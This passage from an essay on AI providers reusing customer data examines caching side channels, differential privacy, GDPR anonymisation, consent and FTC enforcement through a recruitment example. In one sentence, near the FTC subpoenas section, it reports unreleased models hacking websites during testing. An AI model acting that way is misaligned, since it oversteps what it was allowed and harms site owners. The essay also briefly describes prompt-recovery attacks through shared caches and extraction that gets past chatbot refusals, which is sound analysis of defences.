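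Gu and colleagues could confirm a guessed prompt but couldn't read an unknown one. To reconstruct a prompt token by token, an attacker would have to detect the effect of a single additional cached token, and one mistake would ruin every later step. Each attempt also puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, which spoils repeated measurements. Accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. The researchers don't rule out better attacks, particularly on standard templates with a slot for private details, such as "Summarise the file of [name]", where an attacker would only have to guess the name.

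After the researchers disclosed the problem, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed the shared cache before publication. The researchers recommend giving each user a separate cache. This removes the leak and should keep most of the speed gained from caching, because different users rarely send long prompts that begin the same way.

Sharing a cache within an organisation seems safe if the organisation is one company that chooses its own members. It may not be safe for the agency, because the tracker's maker holds the account with the host. Every agency that uses the tracker would belong to the same "organisation" and could share a cache with its rivals. A rival can't easily exploit this, since the tracker's software controls how each prompt begins, but the maker should still ask its host how widely each cache is shared.

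### Frequency thresholds

Atlassian's filter for common patterns is a frequency threshold, which keeps a phrase only if enough customers have used it. With a threshold of five customers, the tracker's maker could suggest "notice period" to everyone and would drop "Hartwell Marine restructuring", which appears only in one agency's files. The maker has to count customers rather than occurrences, because otherwise a single agency could push a client's name over the threshold by typing it 400 times.

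The method needs few resources, but it can miss combinations of terms that identify a person. "Tidal turbine", "Orkney" and "back injury" may each be common enough to pass, even though only one candidate matches all three.

A rival could even use the threshold to find out what other customers are working on. It opens four free accounts and enters "Hartwell Marine restructuring" in each. If the tracker then begins to suggest the phrase, a fifth customer must have used it, so the rival learns that a competitor is working on the same client. A higher threshold makes this more work. Adding randomness to the count makes the result ambiguous, because the tracker sometimes suggests a phrase that only four customers have used and sometimes doesn't suggest one that six have used.

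### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this use of randomness into a mathematical guarantee. It compares what a procedure produces from a dataset with what it would have produced if one record had been missing. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much that record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

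To publish the count of injured engineers in this way, the maker would add a random number to it. With ε = 1, the published figure would typically be off by about one. An employer who saw it rise from 31 to 32 couldn't tell whether a new candidate or the noise had caused the change.

Suppose that, without the candidate's record, the output has a 1% chance of leading her employer to suspect her injury. Ignoring δ, if ε = 1, including her record can raise that chance to at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. This bound holds regardless of what else the employer knows or how much computing power it has, a guarantee no one can make for a de-identified note.

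The guarantee covers one record, but a person may have many. A provider's advertised ε of 0.1 per record looks strict because e^0.1 is only about 1.1. But the agency may hold 50 records on the candidate, counting calls, emails and applications. The limits then add up to 50 × 0.1 = 5, and e^5 is about 148, so the guarantee no longer rules out that a 1% probability could rise to 100%. The allowance δ also grows.

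A business that is the agency's client may appear in still more records, possibly thousands. To protect the agency's secrets, the provider would have to define D′ as the dataset without any of the agency's data, making the whole customer the protected unit. Even this wouldn't fully protect a candidate who had registered with five agencies, since her data would be spread across five units.

Differential privacy requires more noise to hide a whole customer than to hide a single entry. If each customer may contribute up to 50 entries to a count, hiding a customer at ε = 1 takes noise of around 50, compared with around one for a single entry. That much noise would make a count of 31 unusable but barely affect a count of 30,000. Differential privacy therefore loses information about rare events, as a frequency threshold does.

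Training a model under differential privacy applies the same idea at every step. The program calculates how each example would change the parameters, caps that change so that no example can have a large effect, and adds noise to the total. It also tracks how much of the ε it has used over the whole run.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in this way from the start and released it in September 2025. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. By the earlier calculation, a 1% probability could rise to about 7.4%. Google prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training data and detected no memorisation. Training this way reduced the model's quality, and in Google's own comparison VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years before.

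The formal guarantee still protected only individual passages. If details about the candidate appeared in ten separate passages, the limit would be e^20, or about 485 million, which is too high to offer any practical protection. The clean test result suggests that actual leakage is far below that limit. To promise the agency a firm bound, a provider would still have to train with the customer as the protected unit, which would probably reduce the model's quality further.

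Differential privacy also does not stop a model from learning facts about people in general. A model might learn that back injuries are common among turbine engineers and guess that the candidate has one, even if her file was never in the pool. The EDPB distinguishes inferences like this from those drawn from a person's own data, using a comparison much like the mathematical one. If an inference about a person works equally well on data produced without her record, it comes from knowledge about the population.

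### What anonymisation leaves to competitors

Companies' secrets are often the kind of general pattern that these techniques preserve. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI provider 20 years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and repair guides. The provider removes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers before using the material to improve its system. A competitor might still gain a great deal from learning that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to predict a failure three weeks ahead, though it would gain little from learning when one particular machine failed.

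Brown, a technology lawyer, calls the result a "knowledge leak". The competitor gets better predictions from a product that both companies use, without ever seeing the manufacturer's documents. A company's categories can be valuable in the same way, because how it sorts failures by cause and remedy reflects what it has learned about them. Aggregation may make the problem worse by revealing patterns that nobody could see in a single record.

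Differential privacy that protects single records wouldn't help the manufacturer. The rule about vibration rests on thousands of failure records, so the model can learn it without depending on any one of them. If the guarantee instead covered all of a customer's data, the model could learn little that only this manufacturer knew. It could still learn what many manufacturers had discovered independently, which is hardly secret to any one of them.

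A contract can require the provider to erase the records when the relationship ends, but Brown points out that this doesn't necessarily erase what the system has already learned from them. He advises considering not only who owns the data but also what the provider's system may learn from it. His manufacturer is hypothetical, so the example shows how such a leak could happen but not how often it does. A victim might never find out, because it would notice only that its competitors had improved.

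### When data counts as anonymous in law

European data protection law covers only people, so it doesn't help the manufacturer. The GDPR protects the candidate only if the data isn't anonymous. The test is whether the information relates to a person and whether somebody could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. For data to count as anonymous, the probability of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. Identifying someone means distinguishing her from others in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently.

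The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 turn this into three checks. No record should contain a unique combination of details, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. Data is anonymous if it passes all three checks and needs further analysis if it fails any of them. The candidate's de-identified note would probably fail the first two, because so few people do her job in Orkney. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

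Several points in the EDPB's draft would make providers' usual assurances harder to rely on. A recipient's contractual promise not to re-identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. Under the draft, companies should not call data "de-identified" if individuals in it are still identifiable, which would rule out the way many cloud contracts ordinarily use the term.

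The same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to *Pseudonymisation* (Wery, 2025), the ruling means that pseudonymised data can cease to be personal for a recipient. A recipient with no realistic way of identifying who wrote the comments holds anonymous data, even though the sender can still match every code to a name.

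The board had also not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments, and argued that it didn't need to because the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The court rejected this argument. It held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether the data is personal for that organisation. By this reasoning, the agency has to tell the candidate who will receive her details, even if a recipient couldn't identify her.

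The draft guidelines add that whether data is personal for a processor depends on the controller's perspective. If data is personal for the agency, it is personal for any company that handles it on the agency's behalf. The EDPB reasons that a controller could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* describes this as striking, because *SRB* concerned data shared with a processor, though the court couldn't take that relationship into account.

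Either way, the ruling does little to help the tracker's maker. When the maker acts as a processor, the agency's position determines whether the notes are anonymous. If the maker pools the notes for its own purposes, it still holds the original files and can use them to look up the candidate. The ruling matters more to an outside model developer that receives only de-identified notes. Whether the notes are anonymous for that developer depends on its means of identifying the candidate, which increasingly include agents like the one Lermen and colleagues built.

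Models need their own test for anonymity because nobody can read a person's record in a list of parameters. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant probability that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from it, and only an insignificant probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities judge this case by case, partly on how the developer selected its data and how well the model withstood attacks. Given the experiment with the books, a developer that relied only on refusals in its chat product would have trouble meeting the second condition.

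The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wants to write part of the *SRB* ruling into the GDPR. It agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law, on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The European Commission had proposed changing the definition of personal data. The Council kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and added an article on pseudonymisation.

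*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that under this Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the person behind it. If the third party passed the data to someone who can, that would again count as processing personal data. Companies that process data on another's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR, as in the EDPB's draft. The EDPB would have to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

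If the tracker's maker sold coded notes to a model developer, the developer could therefore treat them as outside the GDPR as long as it couldn't identify the candidates. It could no longer do so if it gave the notes to a data broker with a database of engineers. None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate the final text.

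## Consent: who can give it and when it is real

De-identified notes often still count as personal data, so a provider that pools them in Europe needs a legal ground such as consent. Providers elsewhere also cite the terms their customers accepted to defend pooling. Consent matters because it can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. Surgery without the patient's permission, for example, may be assault. Clicking "I agree" doesn't obviously make it acceptable to pool a candidate's medical history, particularly when someone other than the candidate clicked.

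### What valid consent requires

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the data subject's wishes, which she gives through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds a right to withdraw it at any time. For the candidate, these conditions work as follows:

- Her consent is informed if she knows which company wants to use her file and why. A line about "technology partners" in the agency's privacy notice wouldn't tell her that the tracker's maker plans to train a model.
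- It is specific if she agreed to this particular use. Agreeing to a job search isn't agreeing to training, so someone has to ask her about training separately.
- It is freely given if she can refuse without losing something she needs. If she fears that the agency will drop her, her "yes" is worth little. The GDPR's recitals warn against relying on consent where one side has much more power than the other.
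- It is revocable if she can change her mind as easily as she agreed. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and removing her data from a finished model is a technical problem of its own.

Under the recitals, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes also do not count as consent. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for pre-ticked boxes in *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies on an online lottery's website. An opt-out default therefore doesn't give a provider valid consent under EU law, and a provider that uses one in Europe needs a different legal ground, usually legitimate interests.

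### The argument from the contract

Providers rarely claim to have asked people like the candidate. Their defence starts from the contract with the customer, and it needs four premises:

1. The provider told the customer that it would use the data in this way.
2. The customer understood what that meant.
3. The customer could have refused.
4. The customer was entitled to agree for the people its data describes.

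If all four are true, the agency's acceptance of the tracker's terms covers the candidate too. If any is false, the provider may still have an enforceable contract, because contract law generally binds people who sign without reading. But that contract binds only the agency, and it isn't the same as informed consent.

### Telling the customer

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer relations, faced a dispute over consent in 2026. Its Spring '26 release added a switch that lets administrators stop it from using their organisation's data to train "global predictive AI models". Data use was on by default, except for government cloud customers and organisations that had already refused. Until then, customers had to file a support request to opt out. Semjonova reports in *Salesforce’s New AI Data Setting Sparks Debate Over What Customers Agreed To* that many customers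 learned of the practice only when they found the switch. One architect asked whether this was exactly what Salesforce had promised not to do.

Salesforce's defenders replied that the contracts had allowed it for years. Andrew Russo, who runs business systems at a manufacturer, found references to such use in the main agreement dating back to 2018. Francis Pindar, a Salesforce architect, agreed that the terms were "already in the contracts", and added that almost nobody reads them. Salesforce said that each customer's legal agreement governs its access to data, and that the new switch gives customers more visibility.

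The defenders are right that Salesforce disclosed the practice. The company also made refusal easier, which prompted the complaints. But Pindar's remark supports the critics as much as the company. If experienced professionals who work with the product every day didn't know about a term, putting it in the contract hadn't informed them. The evidence is only a handful of public posts, so it doesn't show how many customers were surprised.

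Russo also argued that customers had opted in by using certain AI features. That would be an affirmative act, unlike leaving a setting unchanged. But a recruiter who clicks "summarise" is asking for a summary, and she probably doesn't intend the click as permission to train a model for other companies.

Another problem is that many contracts predate generative AI and allow the provider to "improve" or "enhance" its products. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) warns that such clauses can extend to training unless the customer negotiates a limit. The article cites data from TermScout, a contract-rating company, in which 92% of AI contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needed, compared with 63% across the market. The 92% covers every extra use, not only training. A customer that accepted "improve" in 2019 might reasonably have expected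 bug fixes, so the clause is weak evidence that it agreed to training.

### Understanding the terms

The best-known experiment on reading terms is Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020). They had 543 university students sign up to NameDrop, a fictitious social network. An average adult would have needed about half an hour to read its privacy policy and about 16 minutes to read its terms of service. Of the participants, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All participants saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included a clause about sharing data with the National Security Agency and employers, and another that required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Nearly all participants (98%) missed these clauses.

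Students joining a free social network have less at stake than a company buying software, so the result doesn't apply directly to the agency. But whoever signs up for the tracker at a small agency without a legal department may behave much like the students.

Even a careful reader can struggle to find out whether a company trains AI on their chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They analysed 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. In nearly every case, the main privacy policy left out practices that the company disclosed in a secondary policy or a help page. The researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. Amazon's written policies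 didn't mention AI training, and the researchers inferred the practice from a notice inside its Nova chatbot.

King and colleagues studied only consumer chatbots and note that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training, so their findings don't describe the agency's contract. The findings do show that publishing information is not enough if a team of specialists has to assemble it from half a dozen places.

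Clearer documents would help, but the legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that they would be enough. His *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) argues that giving people notices and choices, and leaving them to weigh the costs and benefits, fails even when those people are rational and well informed. They deal with too many organisations to manage each one separately. Harm also tends to come from combining data that seemed harmless when the person gave it away, often years later and in ways nobody could have predicted. The candidate could understand every word about "content attributes" and still have no way of knowing whether a future agent could link hers to her name.

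Solove thinks the law should still ask people for consent, because banning every use they can't fully evaluate would take away choices that some of them want to make. This is the dilemma in his earlier title. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposes a compromise in which the law would accept that most privacy consent is partly a fiction and let it authorise only limited uses. Whatever a person had clicked, a company relying on her consent would have duties, including to be loyal to her, respect her reasonable expectations and not expose her to unreasonable risk. Under such a rule, the tracker's maker could use an accepted term to justify fixing its search function, but would find it harder to justify training on notes about back injuries.

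### Being able to refuse

Anthropic's 2025 policy change is a useful comparison with Salesforce's because every affected user had to make a choice. Until then, Anthropic had trained only on chats from consumers who opted in. On 28 August 2025, it announced that it would train on new or resumed chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users turned the setting off. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to make a selection to continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep chats for up to five years if users allowed training, and for 30 days, as before, if they didn't.

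The company presented this as a choice, and in some ways it was a real one, since people could refuse and keep the same service, and could change the setting later. But the design of the screen favoured accepting. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. A user who pressed the button without turning the switch off had allowed training. Changing the setting later affects only future chats, because users can't withdraw data that Anthropic has already used. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that even when users opt out, Anthropic may still process chats that it flags for safety review or that users send as feedback.

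A preselected answer can greatly increase how many people appear to consent. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether researchers could contact them about more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to do so, and 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse. Both groups answered the same question, so around half of the "agreement" in the second group came from the form and not from any firm preference. If a provider reports that 90% of its customers contribute data under an opt-out default, that figure is weak evidence of how many want to.

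Defenders of opt-out see this inertia as a problem with opt-in. Fred Cate and Michael Staten argue in *The Fallacy of "Opt-In"* (2001) that both systems leave the final decision with the customer, but opt-in counts everyone who doesn't respond as a refusal. They cite the telephone company U S West, which needed an average of 4.8 calls to reach an adult in each household who could give permission, and never reached a third of the households. Opt-in would count those customers as refusing, although they hadn't objected. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein add in *Nudge* (2008) that designers can't avoid choosing a default, and should generally choose one that makes people better off by their own standards.

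This defence has some force when the use is low-risk and benefits the people who contribute, as better search might. A pool of volunteers only may also be small and unrepresentative. But asking costs less than it did when U S West had to telephone people. Anthropic asked every user on screen, and could have left the switch off or shown two equal buttons without paying for calls. The welfare argument also assumes that whoever sets the default has the contributor's interests in mind, but the tracker's maker benefits from the data whether or not the candidate does.

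The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that AI tools tend to improve with more data but holds in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out of training. Atlassian, however, lets only Enterprise customers refuse to contribute metadata, so everyone else can refuse only by leaving. An agency that has kept its files in one tracker for ten years would have to move them all, retrain its staff and rebuild its workflows. Few people would call that a free choice, especially if the terms changed after the agency had committed.

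Anthropic instead exempts Claude for Work, government and education customers, and companies that use its API, including through Amazon Bedrock. The new default still applied to Pro and Max users, although they pay too. King and colleagues call the general pattern a two-tiered system, in which organisations get privacy automatically while consumers have to ask for it, if they can. Organisations probably get better terms because they bargain and can take large contracts elsewhere. The agency's candidate therefore has protection that depends on which account the recruiter uses. Anthropic may train on her file if he pastes it into a personal Claude account with the switch on, but by default it won't if he uses the company's account.

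### Speaking for other people

Even if the agency read everything, understood it and willingly left the switch on, it would have agreed only to the use of its own information, including its fees and methods. It couldn't waive the candidate's rights unless she had authorised it to, just as a tenant can't consent to a search of the flat next door.

Many contracts deal with this by making the customer responsible for obtaining consent, as Atlassian's does. The clause determines who has to pay if consent is missing, but it doesn't ensure that the customer obtains it. It also doesn't give the agency the information it would need to ask her, such as which models the maker will train.

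American regulators have rejected a similar arrangement for location data. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acted against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, which sold location data obtained from others. The FTC alleged that they hadn't verified that the people concerned had consented. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Freeman and Bowling, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, agreed that this was unfair. The final orders required both companies to check that their suppliers had obtained informed consent. The orders bind only those two companies, and precise location is unusually sensitive. But a note about a back injury arguably is too, and a tracker's maker that relies on an unchecked clause is in a similar position.

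Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead European regulator for a number of global technology companies, questioned some of them about AI agents that connect to a user's email or direct messages. Several had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from these messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, the regulator stressed that the people writing to such a user are likely to have no idea that an agent is reading their messages. It called training on private communications "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and concluded that the practice doesn't comply with the GDPR.

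The companies, which the Data Protection Commission didn't name, committed not to train on private communications. Several also made commitments about "special category" data, such as health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The Commission is still in talks with the companies on this and other issues, and has threatened further action if necessary.

If the agency's assistant were connected to the recruiter's inbox, the candidate's emails about her injury would be the kind of data the regulator had in mind. The recruiter can let an agent read his inbox, but he can't consent on her behalf to training. It's less clear whether the same reasoning covers his own notes of a phone call, because the statement concerns messaging services and isn't a formal decision with published legal reasoning. The statement also reminds people of their right to opt out of training, so the regulator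 evidently doesn't regard all opt-out training as unlawful.

Asking every correspondent would solve the problem of authority in principle, but it wouldn't prevent inference. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum point out in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that once enough people have disclosed something, a company can infer it about others who resemble them. For example, a model might guess the candidate's injury from other engineers' files. They call this the "tyranny of the minority" because the few who agree determine what a company can learn about the many who don't.

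Barocas and Nissenbaum want to keep consent, but they think it is relied on too heavily. A patient who signs a consent form for surgery seldom understands the procedure in detail. She relies on the surgeon's training, professional ethics and outside oversight, and her signature authorises a limited departure from what she could otherwise expect. Data subjects usually have no comparable protections. On this view, society should first settle what a provider may do with customers' files, and use consent only for exceptions.

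Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), offers a way to decide how to set those background rules. It describes any flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes. A flow respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting. The candidate told a recruiter about her back, in confidence, so that he could find her a suitable job. When the tracker's maker trains on that remark, the subject and the information are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed. That change counts against the new flow at first, but the flow may still be justified if it serves the purposes of recruitment better than the old one. Consent is only one possible transmission principle. Others include confidentiality and a doctor's legal duty to report certain diseases.

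The theory explains why the candidate might feel wronged even if nobody identifies her, but it gives less guidance where norms are unsettled. If every tracker pooled its notes for ten years, candidates might come to expect it, and a theory based on expectations could then justify whatever the industry had made normal. Nissenbaum recognises this danger, so she tests established norms against people's interests and the aims of the setting, though people will disagree about those too.

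Salomé Viljoen, in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), questions whether the individual is the right person to ask for consent. Most privacy law concerns what she calls the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data. Viljoen argues that much of the value and harm of data comes from horizontal relations between people who share some feature. A model trained on the candidate's file may help an employer screen out another engineer with a bad back. That engineer has an interest in whether the candidate agrees, but no say in it. Even perfect individual consent would leave him out, so Viljoen favours democratic institutions that decide which uses of data are acceptable for everyone affected.

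Collective decisions have their own drawback, since a majority could approve a use that the candidate strongly objects to. The two approaches can be combined, so that public rules prohibit some uses and individuals decide about the rest. The Irish regulator did something similar. It obtained commitments from the companies not to train on private messages, rather than telling them to write a better consent screen for account holders, and left users to opt out of other training themselves.

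### What the FTC enforces

The United States has no general federal law that requires consent before a company trains on its customers' data. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

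In early 2024, the FTC explained in two blog posts how this applies to AI. The first, which Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024) dates to 9 January, concerns companies that sell access to models. These companies may break the law if they promise, in a contract or an advertisement, not to train on customers' data and then do so. Leaving out an important fact can also count as deception. The FTC expressly meant to protect small businesses and large corporate users as well as individual consumers.

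In its second post, *AI (and other) Companies* (13 February 2024), the FTC says that quietly changing terms could be unfair or deceptive. A company that collected data under one set of privacy commitments can't later drop them unilaterally. The FTC based this on cases that didn't involve language models. In 2004, it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, with changing its privacy policy to allow data sharing without telling customers or getting their consent. In 2023, it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company.

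The February warning concerns changes that are both hidden and retroactive. Anthropic's change was neither, since it came with a pop-up and applied only to new or resumed chats. It is less clear whether the warning covers a provider that announces a change openly but applies it to files customers uploaded years ago. The January post seems to require more than an announcement, because it refers to "affirmative express consent" before a company uses consumers' data for other purposes.

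The FTC's leadership changed in January 2025, and the agency has since withdrawn much of its earlier guidance. *Wired* found that it had removed at least three posts about AI. Together, Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* and Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* name three of the removed posts, and neither of the 2024 warnings is among them. Both warnings appear to have still been online in mid-2026. Slides from a 2025 Privacy + Security Forum conference list the February warning as "In", next to abandoned positions marked "Out", and Freeman and Bowling still included it in May 2026. Blog posts aren't binding, so it matters more whether the current commissioners bring such cases.

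In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegations that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with their locations and other details, even though its privacy policy ruled this out. The recipient had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company that used the photos to train facial recognition models. "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make," said the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau. The commission voted 2–0, with three of its five seats empty.

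The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. OkCupid had shared the photos by September 2014, according to the FTC, but no investigation began until a newspaper article prompted one in 2019. Few users could have discovered the breach on their own.

A January 2026 order against General Motors comes closer to requiring real consent. The FTC alleged that the carmaker had collected and sold drivers' locations and driving behaviour without adequate notice or consent. According to Freeman and Bowling, GM must now obtain affirmative express consent before collecting or sharing such data, and may not infer it from silence. The order binds only GM and its subsidiary OnStar, but the same rule would make the opt-out default used by the tracker's maker unlawful.

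The FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each was more than 50 pages long (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC mainly wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, after unreleased models hacked websites during testing. It also asked for marketing materials and details of privacy policies. Those documents could reveal a broken promise about training, but neither report suggests that the agency suspects one.

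Deception law holds companies to their promises, so more enforcement would do little about a company that never promised not to train on customer data. Salesforce's defenders, for example, could point to terms going back to 2018. If the tracker's maker had reserved the right to train from the start, the candidate would have to rely on the vaguer standard of unfairness. Freeman and Bowling observe that Republican commissioners tend to use that standard more sparingly, though Ferguson sometimes accepts it, as he did in the location cases.

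### A bill to require prior consent

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to close this gap. Their *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), introduced in the US Congress in July 2025, would let people sue anyone who used their data without "express, prior consent", including to train a generative model. In a statement published by Hawley's office, Blumenthal argued that consumers need their own legal tools and shouldn't have to rely on government enforcement alone. In January 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the bill as proposed.

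The bill counters each premise of the argument from the contract. Consent would have to be a clear, affirmative act by the individual, in advance and for the specific use, so neither a default nor the agency's signature would be enough. A company couldn't make consent a condition of using a product unless the product reasonably needed the data. If other companies were to use the data, the individual would have to see and acknowledge a notice that named each of them and was separate from the terms of service, and a link to a privacy policy wouldn't count.

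A successful claimant would receive the largest of three amounts: her actual loss, three times the profit made from her data, or $1,000. Courts could add punitive damages and legal fees, and companies couldn't force claims into private arbitration. The $1,000 minimum matters because the candidate would find it very hard to prove how much she lost through training on her file. The tracker's maker could owe at least $1 billion if it used notes on a million candidates for training without their consent.

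Such a law would not remove Solove's objection about scale. If the candidate is registered with five agencies that each use a dozen software suppliers, she could receive dozens of separate requests. After the first few, she might click through the rest as quickly as the students did.

The bill is also drafted much more broadly than its title suggests. Read literally, it applies to anyone who "uses", "collects" or "processes" information relating to an individual, with training only one example, and the only defence it sets out is consent. The GDPR offers five other legal grounds for cases in which asking for consent would be impractical or would defeat the purpose. Under this bill as written, the agency would need the candidate's express consent to record the former manager's unflattering comment about her, and the manager's as well if the note identified him.

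## Purpose limitation: when improving a service becomes a new purpose

A company with a legal ground for holding the candidate's file still can't use it for anything it likes. The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. A purpose is specified if the controller settled it before collecting the data, and explicit if the controller stated it clearly enough for others to check. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*, issued by Europe's data protection authorities, warns that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

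The rule allows a controller to adopt a new purpose if the data subject consents, if a law provides for it, or if it is compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible, provided the controller has suitable safeguards. Under recital 162, a statistical result must be aggregate data and must not support decisions about particular people. A provider might argue that training is a kind of statistics because it extracts patterns from many records, but the result would still have to meet both conditions. A count of how many agencies search for "notice period" would meet them, but a model that ranks candidates wouldn't.

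### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. It gives them no weights and lets the controller consider others. The agency wrote its notes to find the candidate a job, so any new use has to be compared with that. Suppose the notes could be useful to the tracker's maker in three ways:

- Fixing a bug. The assistant's summaries drop the last line of long notes, and an engineer needs to open the candidate's file to see why.
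- Improving search for this agency. The tracker would learn from the agency's own files and searches which results its recruiters want.
- Training a shared model. The maker would train a candidate-screening model on every agency's notes and sell it to all of them, including this agency's rivals.

Fixing the bug and improving the search are closely linked to the original purpose, because a recruiter can't place the candidate if her file is incomplete or he can't find it. Training the shared model is less closely linked. The maker could call both the original purpose and the training "recruitment", but a purpose defined that broadly would also cover helping a rival agency reject her.

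When a jobseeker tells an employment agency about her back problem, the context of collection includes her relationship with the agency and how she could reasonably expect the information to be used. Most people would expect a business to keep its software working, but she wouldn't expect a company she has never heard of to build a product from something she said in confidence. She also couldn't easily have withheld the information, because she needed a job that suited her back.

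The nature of the data counts against all three uses, because the file contains health information. Even if a use passes the compatibility test, a company may process such data only under one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent. The engineer could often avoid the problem by reproducing the bug with an invented file.

The three uses differ most in their possible consequences for the candidate. The bug fix exposes her file to one engineer. Better search may change which vacancies the agency considers her for, and could harm her if the system learned to copy recruiters who skip people with injuries. The shared model could repeat that pattern at every agency she uses, or reveal details from her file.

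Safeguards can make up for some weakness on the other factors. The maker could delete the engineer's copy afterwards and use what the search learns only within the agency's account. For the shared model, it could leave out health information and train with differential privacy. That would reduce the risk to her, but the purpose would still differ just as much from the one she gave her details for.

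On these factors, the bug fix and the agency's own search are almost certainly compatible. Both also serve the agency, so it can instruct the maker to do them as its processor, and arguably neither is a new purpose. Training the shared model on full notes would probably be incompatible, but training a model on much less revealing data, such as how often recruiters click a button, might be compatible. Calling a use "improvement" therefore doesn't settle whether it is compatible.

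### When a processor reuses the data

If the maker trained the shared model without asking, Article 28(10) would make it the controller for that use. The maker would then need its own legal ground and would have to inform candidates who have never dealt with it.

The agency's permission would not be enough on its own. Passing personal data to another controller is itself processing, so the agency also needs a legal ground for handing over the notes.

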